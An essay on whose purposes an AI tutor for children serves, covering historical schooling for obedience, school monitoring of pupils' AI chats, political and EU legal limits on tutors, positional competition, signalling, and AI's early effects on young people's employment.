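An AI tutor can give adults control over four things. It controls the child's conduct when it locks every other program until she finishes an exercise. It controls her attention when a flashing counter draws her back to the screen. It influences her beliefs through what it asserts, repeats or leaves out. It also gives other people information about her, such as what she typed at nine in the evening and how often she made mistakes.

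Leah can see that the screen is locked and complain about it. She probably won't notice that the tutor's history passages never mention a strike, or that staff can read her messages. Someone other than the pupil therefore has to check for control over belief and information. One kind of control can also produce another. If Leah knows that her teacher may read everything she types, she may stop asking awkward questions even though nobody has forbidden them.

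In *The moment we may be missing*, a blog post for the British Educational Research Association, Gardner-McTaggart and Blyth worry mainly about attention and judgement. They argue that systems that predict and score children's behaviour gradually get them used to responding to prompts, which they call "obedience by design". They present no data, and their argument applies to some designs much more than others. It applies more to a tutor that always picks Leah's next exercise than to one that asks her to choose and give her reasons.

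### Schools that governments built to teach obedience

People suspected that schooling serves control long before AI, and there is historical evidence for it. In *Education or Indoctrination?*, Paglayan (2022) asks why so many undemocratic governments paid for mass primary schooling. In her account, rulers who had lived through violent rebellion came to believe that force and concessions would not keep the peace, and that schools could teach the next generation to accept the state's authority. Frederick II of Prussia, an early promoter of compulsory schooling, wanted country children to learn enough religion and morality not to steal or murder, but he worried that those who learned too much would leave for the cities to become clerks.

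Paglayan collected primary enrolment figures for 40 countries in Europe and Latin America between 1828 and 2015. For 23 of them, she had figures from before and after a civil war. She compared the change in each country's enrolment with the change in countries that had not yet had a civil war. The two groups followed similar trends in the ten years before the wars and then diverged. In the 12 countries where the war took place under an undemocratic government, it raised enrolment by an estimated 11.2 percentage points within 20 years, from an average of 20 per cent just before the war. Banking crises had no such effect, so governments were not simply building schools after any national emergency.

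Higher enrolment doesn't reveal a motive, so Paglayan also studied Chile. In 1859 rebels from the mining province of Atacama came close to defeating the government of President Manuel Montt. Chile passed a national law on primary schooling in 1860, after similar bills had failed in 1843 and 1849. As the government began to carry it out, the number of state primary schools grew fastest in Atacama. The new schools taught Catholic doctrine, so the government was probably not trying to please the former rebels, who had wanted the Church kept out of state affairs. Nor was it just training miners, since there was no comparable growth in Coquimbo, a neighbouring mining province where the government had beaten the rebels easily. Before the war, Montt had mentioned primary schools only briefly in his speeches to Congress. A month after it ended, he told Congress that its most urgent task was a school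 system that would correct the bad habits of the masses.

The Chilean evidence is stronger on motive than the comparison between countries, where other upheavals may have coincided with the wars. Enrolment also depends on whether families send their children, not only on what governments provide. Paglayan doesn't claim that the policy worked. Peasants who learned to read from books about obedience could also read pamphlets against the king, and Paglayan allows that schooling may have made some countries less stable.

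### Bowles and Gintis on training for the workplace

In *Schooling in Capitalist America*, the economists Bowles and Gintis (1976) argue that schools prepare children to take orders at work. According to their correspondence principle, schools do this mainly through their structure rather than the content of lessons. Pupils answer to teachers as workers answer to managers, have little say over what they do, and work for grades as adults work for wages. Schools for working-class children emphasize following rules more, while elite colleges leave students to supervise themselves, as their future jobs will require.

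Their colleague Peter Meyer studied 237 final-year pupils at one high school in New York State. He compared their grades with 16 personality traits, after allowing for their IQ and college-entrance test scores. Dependable, punctual and persistent pupils got higher grades than their test scores predicted, while creative, independent and aggressive pupils got lower ones. Richard Edwards had found a similar pattern in supervisors' ratings of about 240 government office workers in Boston.

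The study covered a single school, and Bowles and Gintis accept that cognitive test scores predicted grades better than personality did. Part of the match also has an innocent explanation. Persistence helps people finish almost anything, including organising a strike, so teachers and managers could value it for separate reasons. This doesn't explain as easily why creative pupils lost marks.

Bowles and Gintis (2002), in *Schooling in Capitalist America Revisited*, reviewed 58 estimates from 25 American studies. On average, allowing for people's cognitive test scores reduced the estimated effect of a year of schooling on earnings by only 18 per cent. Most of the earnings benefit therefore seems to come from something those tests do not measure. Bowles and Gintis think personality and habits are a large part of it, but they acknowledge that unmeasured skills could explain some of the effect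 of such traits.

They also address an objection to their own theory, that there could have been no civil rights movement if schools simply instilled obedience in passive children. They now say that schools influence children by choosing the adults who serve as their models and by rewarding and penalising behaviour, both of which leave children able to think and resist.

An AI tutor rewards behaviour in small ways many times an evening. A developer can check which behaviour it favours by giving it pairs of equally correct solutions, one that follows its last hint and one that uses a different method. If Leah shares £60 in the ratio 2:3 by drawing five boxes, and the tutor praises her less than a pupil who used the formula it recommended, it is teaching pupils to do as they are told as well as how to use ratios.

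### Why history does not settle the matter

An institution's origins don't determine its present purpose. Governments paid for early computers partly to calculate the paths of shells, but that doesn't explain why a hospital uses one now. Girardot, writing for Paglayan's university, reports that Paglayan's later book, *Raised to Obey*, also draws on present-day evidence and argues that schools around the world still fail to develop critical thinking. But a school can fail to teach critical thinking because it is hard to teach. To show that an AI tutor serves control over the child, a critic would need evidence about that tutor, such as the reward used to train it or records of what its buyers asked for.

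The history is still a reason to check whether the objective serves control over the child. Schools have inherited routines such as working in silence and asking permission to speak, and a developer who trains a tutor on records of ordinary lessons may copy these routines without asking what they are for.

Some reviewers accept Paglayan's history but dispute what it implies about obedience. Education Next's *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools* argues that obedience can be a path to freedom. The Cato Institute's review of the book, *Raised to Obey*, suggests that teaching children to respect authority and settle disputes peacefully may be meant to protect a liberal society. This has some merit, since nobody is free to argue in a room where the loudest person always wins. But obeying a law that citizens can criticise and repeal is different from believing that good people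 never question the government. An AI tutor could teach Leah to obey such laws without teaching her that belief if it explained how people have changed laws they thought unjust.

Bowles and Gintis accept that every society has to shape its children somehow. For them, the critical question about this shaping is "What for?"

### When adults may direct a child

The best argument for control is that children need it to learn and to be safe. Leah can't concentrate on fractions while two boys throw pens across her desk, and if the school refused to control their conduct, the boys would decide whether the class could work. If the school doesn't limit what Leah can open on her tablet, games companies will compete for her attention, and they care even less than the school does about whether she understands ratio. Younger children also face dangers they can't judge. A six-year-old may tell a stranger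 online where she lives, and respecting her choices doesn't make it right to let her.

This justifies a lot of direction, but only for certain purposes. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that people are dominated when someone else can interfere in their choices at will, even if that person never does. A slave with a kind master is therefore still dominated. By this standard, something must limit what the adults who run Leah's tutor can do with it, even if they mean well.

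One limit is that they may act only on reasons Leah could accept later, whatever religion or way of life she chooses. Clayton sets this standard for parents. "You had to be quiet so that the others could work" meets it, but "You had to be quiet so that you would get used to it" does not, because only an adult who already valued submission would accept it. Leah's actual approval at 25 is a poor test, since years of training in obedience could produce it. The school could also easily invent a good reason afterwards, so it should publish its reason before it switches a restriction on.

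Control should also have an end date. A teacher might reasonably block every other program for the 20 minutes of a test. A block that lasts all year and also applies at Leah's home needs a new justification each time circumstances change, and somebody has to be responsible for checking that it still has one. Records should have an end date too. A note that she cried over fractions at 12 may help her teacher this week, but it should not be available to a sixth form deciding whether to admit her.

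Leah also needs to be able to take her objections to a person who can change the rule and must answer her. Complaining to the tutor isn't enough if the tutor can only apologise.

### Monitoring of devices and AI conversations

Control over information has become common, at least in the United States. A Brookings Institution report found that 88 per cent of teachers say their schools monitor classroom devices, according to The Blaze's *Parents weren't asked. Many still don't know* (2026), an opinion piece that fiercely opposes the practice. O'Daffer and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, examined the websites of 14 companies that sell such monitoring to schools. Twelve advertise monitoring around the clock, including outside school. Ten use AI to flag pupils' activity, but only six say a person on a second team reviews the flags. Pupils whose only computer belongs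 to the school are monitored more than classmates who have their own.

The companies now also monitor conversations with AI. Klein (2026), in *Real-Time Data Shows Exactly How Students Use AI on School Technology*, reports figures from Securly, an American company that sells internet filtering. Securly analysed nearly 1.2 million interactions between pupils and AI tools in more than 1,300 school districts, from December 2025 to February 2026. About one in five broke a district's rules or raised some other concern. Of the requests that the software deflected, 95 per cent came from pupils who wanted the AI to do their schoolwork.

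About 2 per cent of all interactions, or more than 24,000, suggested possible violence, cyberbullying or self-harm. One pupil asked for help with an email telling their mother about suicidal thoughts. Securly revealed that pupil's identity to the district so staff could step in.

A case like this is a strong reason for some monitoring. But Securly sells the service, and its figures don't show how many of the 24,000 pupils' messages were false alarms or what happened after the alerts. O'Daffer and Bloss found little research on whether monitoring works. Local information is also scarce. In *Houston-area districts confirm A.I. monitoring tools on student devices*, two districts confirmed that they use AI monitoring, but FOX 26 could not establish how often alerts are wrong or how long anyone keeps the data.

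False alarms matter because serious danger is rare. If 10 of a school's 1,000 pupils are in danger, and the software flags 9 of them along with 5 per cent of everyone else, it flags about 50 pupils who are safe. Only about 15 per cent of the pupils it flags are in danger. That may be acceptable if a flag leads to a quiet talk with a counsellor, but much less so if it sends the police to the pupil's home. Two of the 14 companies say their own staff respond to crises and may contact the police at their discretion.

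The three questions help separate the parts of a monitoring system. A school gains some protection from blame when it can show that it was watching, and the number of flags can rise without any child getting help. Without that protection, the school would probably still want alerts about suicide, but it would have much less reason to keep a list of the games Leah plays on a Saturday.

### What parents see

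A parent may first learn of a child's conversations with an AI system through an alert. EdSurge's *With Teens Comfortable Confiding in AI, Should Schools Embrace It* (2026) describes a case in Putnam County, Florida, where pupils can talk about their problems to an AI platform called Alongside. One evening the platform sent the school counsellor, Brittani Phillips, a "severe" alert about an eighth-grader (aged 13 or 14). She spent the evening on the phone with his mother and also called the police. The boy, now in ninth grade, greets her in the corridor, and she thinks the episode built trust with the family. Nobody can know what would have happened without the alert, but it reached an adult who knew him and acted within hours.

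Phillips tells pupils that their chats are confidential until they can't be. OpenAI took a similar approach when it introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. Parents could not read a linked teenager's conversations, but OpenAI might notify them if its systems and reviewers found signs of serious risk.

Leah's mother might want to read every conversation instead. As a trustee she has a good claim to know that Leah is stuck on fractions, but she could learn that from a summary. If she read the full text, she would also see Leah admit that she has been pretending to understand since Year 4. Leah might stop admitting such things if she knew her mother was reading, and the tutor would lose the information it most needs. Whatever the adults decide, they should tell Leah before she starts typing, because she can't object to access she doesn't know about.

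### Political requirements on what an AI may say

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. The measures cover generative AI in general, including tutors that companies sell to Chinese families. A pupil who asks such a tutor about the 1989 protests in Tiananmen Square is unlikely to get a full answer.

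The ruling party gains when a tutor follows these rules. A tutor can follow them perfectly while its pupils learn less history, and it is hard to see why anyone would choose them if the party gained nothing. But the same measures require companies to prevent children from becoming dependent on AI, which is plainly meant to protect the child. Anyone checking a law or contract therefore has to assess each requirement separately.

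Elected politicians also try to control what schools teach. According to Education Next, Donald Trump responded to the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020 by convening a commission to promote "patriotic education", and Republican state legislators then barred teaching about racism and other "divisive concepts". These measures didn't concern AI, but if a school copied such a ban into its AI tutor's written instructions, the ban would apply to every conversation at once. A teacher who has to skip a subject can at least let the class see that she is skipping it. An authority with the opposite politics could just as easily instruct a tutor to present its own view of racism as the only reasonable one. Both instructions would conflict with non-repression, one of Gutmann's limits on what a majority may do through schools.

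A school can test for this kind of control by asking the tutor the same disputed questions with and without the local instructions and publishing any differences. The test would not detect a slant from the tutor's training, because both sets of answers would share it. To find that slant, the school would have to compare the tutor's answers with those of other makers' systems and good textbooks.

### The European ban on inferring emotions in schools

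Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits one form of control over information, the sale or use of AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

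Guidelines that the European Commission published two days later give two main reasons. The science behind such systems is doubtful, because people express the same emotion differently across cultures and situations. Pupils are also in a weak position to refuse. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but they include several examples from education:

| Use by a school or university | Does the ban apply? |
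|---|---|
| Inferring pupils' interest or attention from their faces | Yes |
| Tracking eye movements in an online exam to detect cheating | No |
| Using the same eye tracking to detect anxiety | Yes |
| Requiring pupils to use a language app that recognises emotions | Yes |
| Emotion recognition in role-play for trainee actors, with no effect on their marks | No |

The classroom tutor that rewarded time on task would break this ban if it used a camera to judge whether Leah looked interested. It could still count her minutes and her disruptions, because neither is an emotion.

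The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, which is data about a person's body or behaviour, such as their face, voice or typing rhythm. It applies to a tutor that infers Leah is upset from the way she hits the keys, but not to one that infers it from the words "I hate this". This distinction makes sense if the main worry is unreliable science, but much less if the worry is that schools know too much about pupils' feelings, since what Leah writes may reveal more than her face does.

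Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* also notes that it is unclear whether the ban covers moods as well as emotions, or systems that detect emotions only as a side effect of another task. The medical exception covers only certified medical devices, and the safety exception covers only protecting life and health, so a school can't use either to monitor stress or general well-being.

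England has no equivalent ban, and under its standards for AI products, developers should look for "negative emotional cues" (Chantler-Hicks, *AI used in schools should 'detect signs of learner distress'*). A company that sells the same tutor in both places could meet the English standard by analysing what pupils write and leaving the camera off, but it would still have to decide what else to do with the results. Under the Commission's guidelines, a school that relies on the safety exception may not use the data for any other purpose. English schools could adopt the same rule for text, so that a message in which Leah says she can't cope reaches a counsellor but never becomes part of the tutor's reward.

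## Checking whether the objective serves status or employers

A tutor that leaves Leah free to think and speak as she likes can still serve someone else's purpose. The people who set its objective may mainly want her to outrank other children or to fit a particular job. These aims are harder to spot than an attempt to control her, because a high rank and a job also benefit her.

Suppose the company that makes Leah's tutor sells a version to parents and promises that it will raise a child's rank in her year group. Leah moves up from 90th out of 180 to 60th. Each of the 30 pupils she overtakes drops one place, so together they lose as many places as she gains. If all 180 families buy the tutor and every pupil improves by the same amount, nobody's rank changes, and the company has not kept its promise to any of them, even though the pupils may all have learned some mathematics.

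### Positional goods

Rank is a positional good, which means its value to the person who has it depends on how much of it others have. The revision website tutor2u contrasts such goods with a warm winter coat, which is just as useful when others have one too. The economist Fred Hirsch, who introduced the term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), compared competition for position to a crowd in which one person sees better by standing on tiptoe, but nobody sees better once everyone does it. Qualifications can work the same way. If twice as many people get degrees while the number of good jobs stays the same, employers can ask for a degree for jobs that didn't use to require one, and many of the extra graduates end up in jobs they could have had without a degree.

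Education is only partly a positional good. Levine's *what kind of a good is education?* discusses Sigal Ben-Porath and Michael Johanek's view that it is private, public and positional at once. When Leah learns ratio, she can work out which bottle of shampoo is cheaper, her neighbours get a fellow voter who can follow a budget, and she moves ahead of another applicant for a sixth form. Only the last benefit requires someone else to lose out. *Education as a positional good* (Adnett, 2000) reports a stronger claim, that the total benefit from a positional good is fixed, so one person can gain only if another loses. This is true of school places but not of reading, which is more useful to Leah when her friends can read her messages.

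### A race for 20 places

Suppose 100 pupils apply to a sixth form that admits the 20 with the highest exam marks. Each applicant spends 200 hours with an AI tutor and gains 10 marks. The mark needed for entry also rises by 10, and the same 20 get in. Together the applicants have spent 20,000 hours, about as long as 21 pupils spend in lessons in a year (at five hours a day for 190 days), and the only benefit is whatever the learning is worth in itself.

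Suppose 100 applicants each spend 200 hours preparing for a competitive exam. What they learn could be worth a lot if they spend the time on fractions and algebra. If each applicant would have given up 120 hours just for that learning, the net loss falls to 80 hours each, or 8,000 in all. If each would have given up more than 200 hours, the competition has left them all better off. But practice at spotting the misleading options in a multiple-choice paper is worth almost nothing after the exam.

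The applicants can't easily stop, even if they all see the waste. Suppose Leah and another applicant, Maya, are tied for the last place, and each values it as much as 500 hours of free time. If neither practises, chance decides between them, so each can expect the equivalent of 250 hours. Practising takes 200 hours and guarantees the place if the other girl doesn't practise. The table shows Leah's expected net gain in hours in each case, excluding the value of what she learns.

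| | Maya does not practise | Maya practises |
|---|---|---|
| Leah does not practise | 250 | 0 |
| Leah practises | 300 | 50 |

Leah does better by practising whether or not Maya does, and the same is true for Maya. So both practise, and each can expect 50 instead of the 250 she could expect if neither did. Both would gain from an agreement to stop, but neither could check that the other was keeping it. Leah's mother therefore isn't foolish to ask for four hours a day. The New York families who preferred schools with high-attaining pupils, regardless of how effective the schools were, may also have been thinking about their children's position relative to others.

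Halliday (2016), in *Private education, positional goods, and the arms race problem*, argues that markets in education tend to distort the balance between its screening function, which is to act as a gatekeeper, and its role in helping children develop for adult life. He thinks this is more than an accident of particular markets, because education is partly positional, and he concludes that markets in education need restricting. A company that sells tutoring to anxious parents illustrates his point. An evening on why an hour has sixty minutes may do more for Leah's adult life than an evening of past papers, but only the past papers will put her ahead of Maya, and Leah's mother knows that other mothers are paying for them.

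In *Poverty, Partiality, and the Purchase of Expensive Education*, Freiman objects to the popular proposal to cap what families may spend on education. He argues that rich parents will favour their own children anyway, and that without a cap they do so in ways that do more for poorer children. AI tutors could be an example if early customers paid for the research that later made the product cheap enough for Leah's school. This is a serious argument against limiting what parents buy, but it gives a developer no reason to train a tutor to raise students' rank, since the benefits to poorer children come from better teaching.

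The tutor can change who gets in if only some applicants have it. Suppose the 50 from richer homes use it and the other 50 do not. Some of the richer pupils then get in only because of their 10 extra marks, and giving everyone the tutor would restore the original order. England's plan to provide tutors for disadvantaged pupils can therefore make the competition between applicants fairer even where the number of places is fixed, but this benefit shrinks if better-off families respond by paying for more hours.

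### Status competition in South Korea

Most South Korean children spend evenings or weekends in private institutes and cram schools, and the country's birth rate is among the lowest in the world. In *Status Externalities in Education and Low Birth Rates in Korea*, Kim, Tertilt and Yum (2024) argue that the two are connected because parents who compare their children with other people's feel they must spend more when others do. Each child then costs more, so they have fewer.

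Kim and colleagues used a survey that has followed a sample of about 5,000 households since 1998, and found evidence that some families' spending on private education affects what others spend. This pattern alone does not show why. Parents may want to keep up with other families, or they may hear from each other which cram schools are good.

The effect on births comes from a mathematical model in which parents care about their children's relative standing. The economists fitted the model to Korea and then removed the concern with status, which raised fertility in the model by 28 per cent. Nobody has observed a Korea without status competition to check this against. The estimate is also sensitive to how the economists set up the model, since an April 2022 draft put it at 15 per cent.

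Kim and colleagues also used the model to look for the best policy for the present generation, and found it was an education tax of 22 per cent with moderate payments to parents. In their model, this would raise average fertility by about 11 per cent and cut education spending by 39 per cent. Later generations might not be better off, because they would have less human capital. So even in a model designed around wasteful competition, some tutoring teaches children something useful. Mahler, Tertilt and Yum (2025) have since applied the same idea to a broader set of countries.

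Governments have also tried blunter limits. Seoul imposed a 10 pm curfew on cram schools, and China began to ban private after-school tutoring in 2021. A curfew on cram schools does little to limit the use of an AI tutor on a child's own tablet, but the tutor's maker can cap daily use in the software. A company that did this alone might lose customers to competitors that didn't, for the same reason that Leah can't safely stop before Maya does. The limit would work better if a regulator required it of every company.

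### How far qualifications are signals

Leah's exam results may affect her pay because employers value what she learned (human capital) or because they treat a qualification as evidence of ability she already had (signalling). Suppose she passes mathematics at 16 and later earns £2,000 a year more than she would have without the pass. If the whole sum reflects what she learned, the country produces about £2,000 a year more. If it is all signalling, she has mostly taken a job that another person of equal ability would have had. A minister who multiplied £2,000 by 450,000 pupils to show what AI tutors are worth would be assuming that none of the £2,000 is signalling.

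The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The Case against Education* (2018) that most of the extra pay from education is due to signalling. His best guess is about 80 per cent, so in this example the country would gain only £400. He points out that students spend years on subjects few of them will use at work, and that adults forget most of what they studied, yet employers still pay more to people who studied it. He also relies on the sheepskin effect, in which completing the final year of a course adds much more to pay than the year before it, though students presumably do not learn much more in that final year.

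Clark and Martorell (2014), in *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma*, found a way to separate the value of the diploma from the value of the learning. In some American states, pupils have to pass an exit exam to get a high-school diploma. If the pass mark is 70, a pupil who scores 71 knows hardly more than one who scores 69, but only the first gets the diploma. Martorell and Clark explain in their 2010 working paper that pupils just above and just below the pass mark should otherwise look the same to firms. Suppose employers pay people with diplomas $3 an hour more because diploma holders are better workers on average. The pupil with 71 would get the full $3 extra if employers go by the diploma, but almost nothing extra if they can judge what each person can do. In his summary of the results, Clark reports little evidence of diploma signalling effects.

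In a blog post, *Martorell and Clark's "The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma"*, Caplan considers the working paper one of the neatest studies on the subject. He acknowledges that the sheepskin effect might reflect human capital if a course is worth little until it is complete, just as a car is hard to drive with a tyre missing, but adds that in practice most researchers interpret the effect as signalling.

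The diploma study is strong evidence about the certificate it examined, but it covers only part of Caplan's claim. Pupils near the pass mark are mostly weaker ones, and a diploma that most young Americans have may do little to distinguish one applicant from another. Employers could still rely on signals such as university degrees. The study also compares pupils who had all stayed at school, so it doesn't show whether employers treat years of schooling as a signal. Bowles and Gintis found that test scores account for little of the earnings benefit of schooling, and signalling as well as personality could help explain the rest.

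A developer doesn't have to settle what percentage of education's benefit is signalling. Leah needs the pass under either theory, because many courses require it, but the country gains much from a tutor raising everyone's grades only under the human capital theory. Being able to solve a new ratio problem alone is valuable to her however employers set her pay. The larger the share of signalling, the weaker the case for any extra hour that improves her grade without improving what she can do.

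### What a job is worth to the person who has it

Employment is still a worthwhile aim. Someone who can earn her own living is less likely to depend on another person's goodwill. She can leave a cruel partner, refuse a relative's conditions and pay for her own drum kit. Many people also find friends and a sense of purpose at work. Economic productivity is one of the six capacities that Brighouse and colleagues want education to support, and it probably matters most to pupils whose families have no savings or useful contacts. Employment also benefits other people. Leah, for example, will rely on the people who repair the lifts and staff the hospital she uses.

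Diane Reay, an emeritus professor of education at Cambridge, takes a much harsher view of employment as an aim. In *Why would you?*, Reay (2025) argues that social mobility and preparation for the labour market are both unambitious aims, and that English schools fail to achieve even those. About 65 per cent of pupils in England expect to become professionals, but only 20 per cent of employees have professional jobs. She draws on the historian R. H. Tawney, who saw social mobility as a way of turning a few would-be manual workers into doctors and barristers. In her account, pursuing social mobility leaves the majority feeling like failures and neglects what they could do.

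Reay's figures are a good reason not to promise every pupil a professional job. If the share of such jobs stayed at 20 per cent, at least 45 of every 100 pupils would be disappointed however well an AI tutor taught them, as in the race for 20 places. The figures are a weaker argument against preparing pupils for work, because an aim can be worth pursuing even when schools are bad at it. Reay also reports that half of pupils in the UK feel school has done little to prepare them for adult life, and some of them may well want more preparation for work.

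Her stronger point is that other aims disappear when earning becomes the purpose of learning. Few employers pay extra for someone who notices that a friend is unhappy or can explain why a law is unjust. An objective based on job offers would reward the tutor for developing these abilities in students only if an employer wanted them.

### Where employers' interests differ from Leah's

An employer's account of the skills it needs is useful evidence about work, but the employer also has its own interests. A firm that needs 50 technicians would like 500 young people to qualify, because it can then choose the best and pay them less. The other 450 bear the cost of training they can't use. The economist Gary Becker argued in *Human Capital* (1964) that firms have good reason to pay for skills useful only to them, but little reason to pay for skills a worker can take to a competitor. If a company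 asks schools to teach its own ordering software, it may be asking the public to pay for training it would otherwise have to provide itself.

Employers' demand also changes faster than a child grows up. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites a survey in which American employers' median plan for hiring the class of 2026 went from a 2.4 per cent cut in the autumn to a 5.6 per cent increase by spring. Leah is 12, and if she goes to university, she won't look for a graduate job until about 2035.

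Suppose she can choose between narrow training for one occupation and a general education. Narrow training pays 100 if demand for the occupation holds and 40 if it falls, while general education pays 75 either way. If *p* is the probability that demand holds, narrow training pays more on average when:

100*p* + 40(1 − *p*) > 75

This simplifies to 60*p* > 35, so *p* has to be above about 58 per cent. At 70 per cent, narrow training pays 82 on average, which beats 75. But three in ten of those who choose it get 40, and if rent and food cost 50, a family without savings could sensibly refuse it.

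Employers face different figures. A firm can hire technicians while demand holds and dismiss them when it falls, so the technicians, not the firm, have to live on the 40. The firm might therefore recommend the training even when *p* is 30 per cent and trainees average only 58.

The break-even point depends on how well people can retrain and how many pupils enter the same occupation. If a technician who loses her job can retrain and earn 60, narrow training is the better bet once *p* exceeds 37.5 per cent, so good adult education makes specialising safer. But if every AI tutor in the country steers pupils towards the same occupation, the extra applicants may bring its pay down from 100 to 85, and *p* then has to be above about 78 per cent. A forecast that is safe for one child to follow may therefore be unsafe if a whole generation follows it.

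### Vocational and general education over a working life

In *General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Lifecycle*, Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues (2017) studied whether this trade-off exists in practice. They compared how employment changes with age for people with vocational education and people with general education, using data from 11 countries in the International Adult Literacy Survey of the 1990s.

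To illustrate the method with invented figures, suppose that at 25, 88 per cent of people with vocational education have jobs, compared with 80 per cent of those with general education, and that at 55 the figures are 66 and 72 per cent. The vocational group starts 8 points ahead and finishes 6 behind, a change of 14 points. Comparing the groups at a single age would mix the effect of the education with differences between the people who chose it. If those differences affect employment equally at every age, they cancel out when the researcher looks only at how the gap changes.

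Hanushek and colleagues found strong support for the trade-off, especially in countries that emphasise apprenticeships. People with vocational education were more likely to have jobs when young, but this advantage shrank with age and eventually reversed. The economists attribute this to technological change, because someone who learned one set of techniques at 18 may find it harder to adapt at 50. An earlier version from 2011, covering 18 countries, reached the same conclusion after adjusting for ability.

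The cancelling assumption could fail if vocational courses attracted different kinds of pupils in the 1950s and the 1980s. Manual work is also harder on the body at 60, which may explain some of the decline, rather than outdated skills. But Hanushek and colleagues also found the pattern within groups of occupations in German data, so physically hard jobs probably don't explain all of it. The early advantage is also real. A young man who would otherwise be unemployed at 20 may be right to take an apprenticeship, and a year without work can itself do lasting damage.

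### What AI has done to young people's jobs so far

Language models now do much of the work that firms used to give to beginners, so *p* has become harder to guess. In a ZipRecruiter survey cited by KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), 47 per cent of recent American graduates said AI had already affected hiring in their field, though economists disagree about whether it has.

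*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month up to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

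Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and the economists found no sign of economy-wide job losses. Firms were hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to support their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these figures as early indicators and don't claim that AI caused the whole gap. Employment in exposed and less exposed occupations had already moved differently before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. The difference between the most and least exposed groups also falls from about 18 percentage points to 9 after adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees. That could mean something else is hurting jobs for graduates, or AI is affecting young people through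 those jobs. Government records show a similar pattern to the payroll data. Tucker (2026), in *You’re (not) Hired*, estimates that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 per cent in the most exposed industries over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a different measure, unemployment, and found no such damage. They studied graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, using the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of American households. Those months matter because unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in summer, when new graduates start looking for work. The rate in summer 2026 did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees.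 Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not searching added nearly two percentage points to the rate but did not change the conclusion.

Fairlie and Wu found some evidence linking unemployment to occupations that people can do remotely. Harvard economist David Deming also suspects that remote work plays a role. He told OPB in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. Remote work may explain part of the change, but the gap in the payroll data persists after adjusting for it and was still widening in 2026.

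The two main studies reach different results, but both could be accurate. If a graduate who would have become a junior programmer takes a job in a shop, employment in exposed occupations falls while unemployment stays the same. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) measured how exposed each college subject is to AI through the jobs its graduates usually take. According to the Census Bureau's summary, employment among graduates of the most exposed subjects initially fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13 per cent, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. The household survey also includes far fewer young graduates than the payroll records do, so Fairlie and Wu could have missed a modest effect.

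A parent in 2015 might have put *p* for computer programming at 90 per cent. *The Bottom Rung*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, lists computer science graduates among those with the highest unemployment, alongside graduates in anthropology and art history. Students are already reacting, and a Goldman Sachs analysis reported by Fortune (2026) suggests that they may be switching subjects faster than in earlier shifts in demand. If too many of them choose the same safe alternative, pay in that field could fall too.

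The assumption that general education pays 75 either way may also be wrong. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks, more easily than knowledge gained from experience. Codified knowledge is the core of formal education, so a general education made up mainly of textbook facts could lose value too.

*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) gives some indication of which skills would keep their value. Rost and Stephany asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity, and randomly varied the kind of work. Managers were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a beginner when the work required judgement, knowledge of the context and independent problem-solving than when it was standardised. The managers were responding to an imagined case, and AI may do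 such work well by the time Leah needs a job. Still, whichever occupation she chooses, the result gives her more reason to practise unfamiliar problems without help than to memorise methods.

### Signs of each aim in a tutor's measures

A school can often tell which aim a tutor serves by looking at what its maker measures. Each measure in the table is a reason to ask questions, but not proof, since a company may use it for an innocent reason.

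| What the company measures | Aim it may reveal | A better measure or rule |
|---|---|---|
| A pupil's rank in her year | Status | Which new problems she can solve alone |
| How many users win places at selective schools | Status | Their learning compared with that of similar pupils without the tutor |
| Marks on past papers | Status | Marks on the same ideas in an unfamiliar form |
| Badges for one firm's software | Employers | Skills that also work in a competitor's software |
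| Match with this year's job advertisements | Employers | Skills that many occupations use, with regular review |
| Predicted earnings at 30 | Status or employers | Earnings as one outcome among several, kept out of the reward |

To check whether the objective serves status, the school can ask whether Leah's score would still rise if every other child improved just as much. The number of ratio problems she can solve would rise, but her rank would stay the same. A developer might measure relative standing without calling it rank, for example by subtracting the class average from each pupil's mark. If the whole class uses the tutor, these scores always add up to zero, whether the average mark is 40 or 80, so the developer can't use the total to tell a good tutor from a useless one.

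Measures that compare paying customers with other pupils are worse. Suppose the company advertises that pupils on its paid version score 8 marks higher than those on its free version. The company could widen this gap by improving the paid version or by making the free one less helpful. The school should ask for the two groups' results separately and reject a contract that rewards the company for the difference.

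Families sometimes need to know a child's rank. If Leah is applying for one of 20 places, her mother can't judge her chances without some idea of how the other 99 applicants are doing. The tutor could give them that information when they ask, while its reward depends only on what Leah can do.

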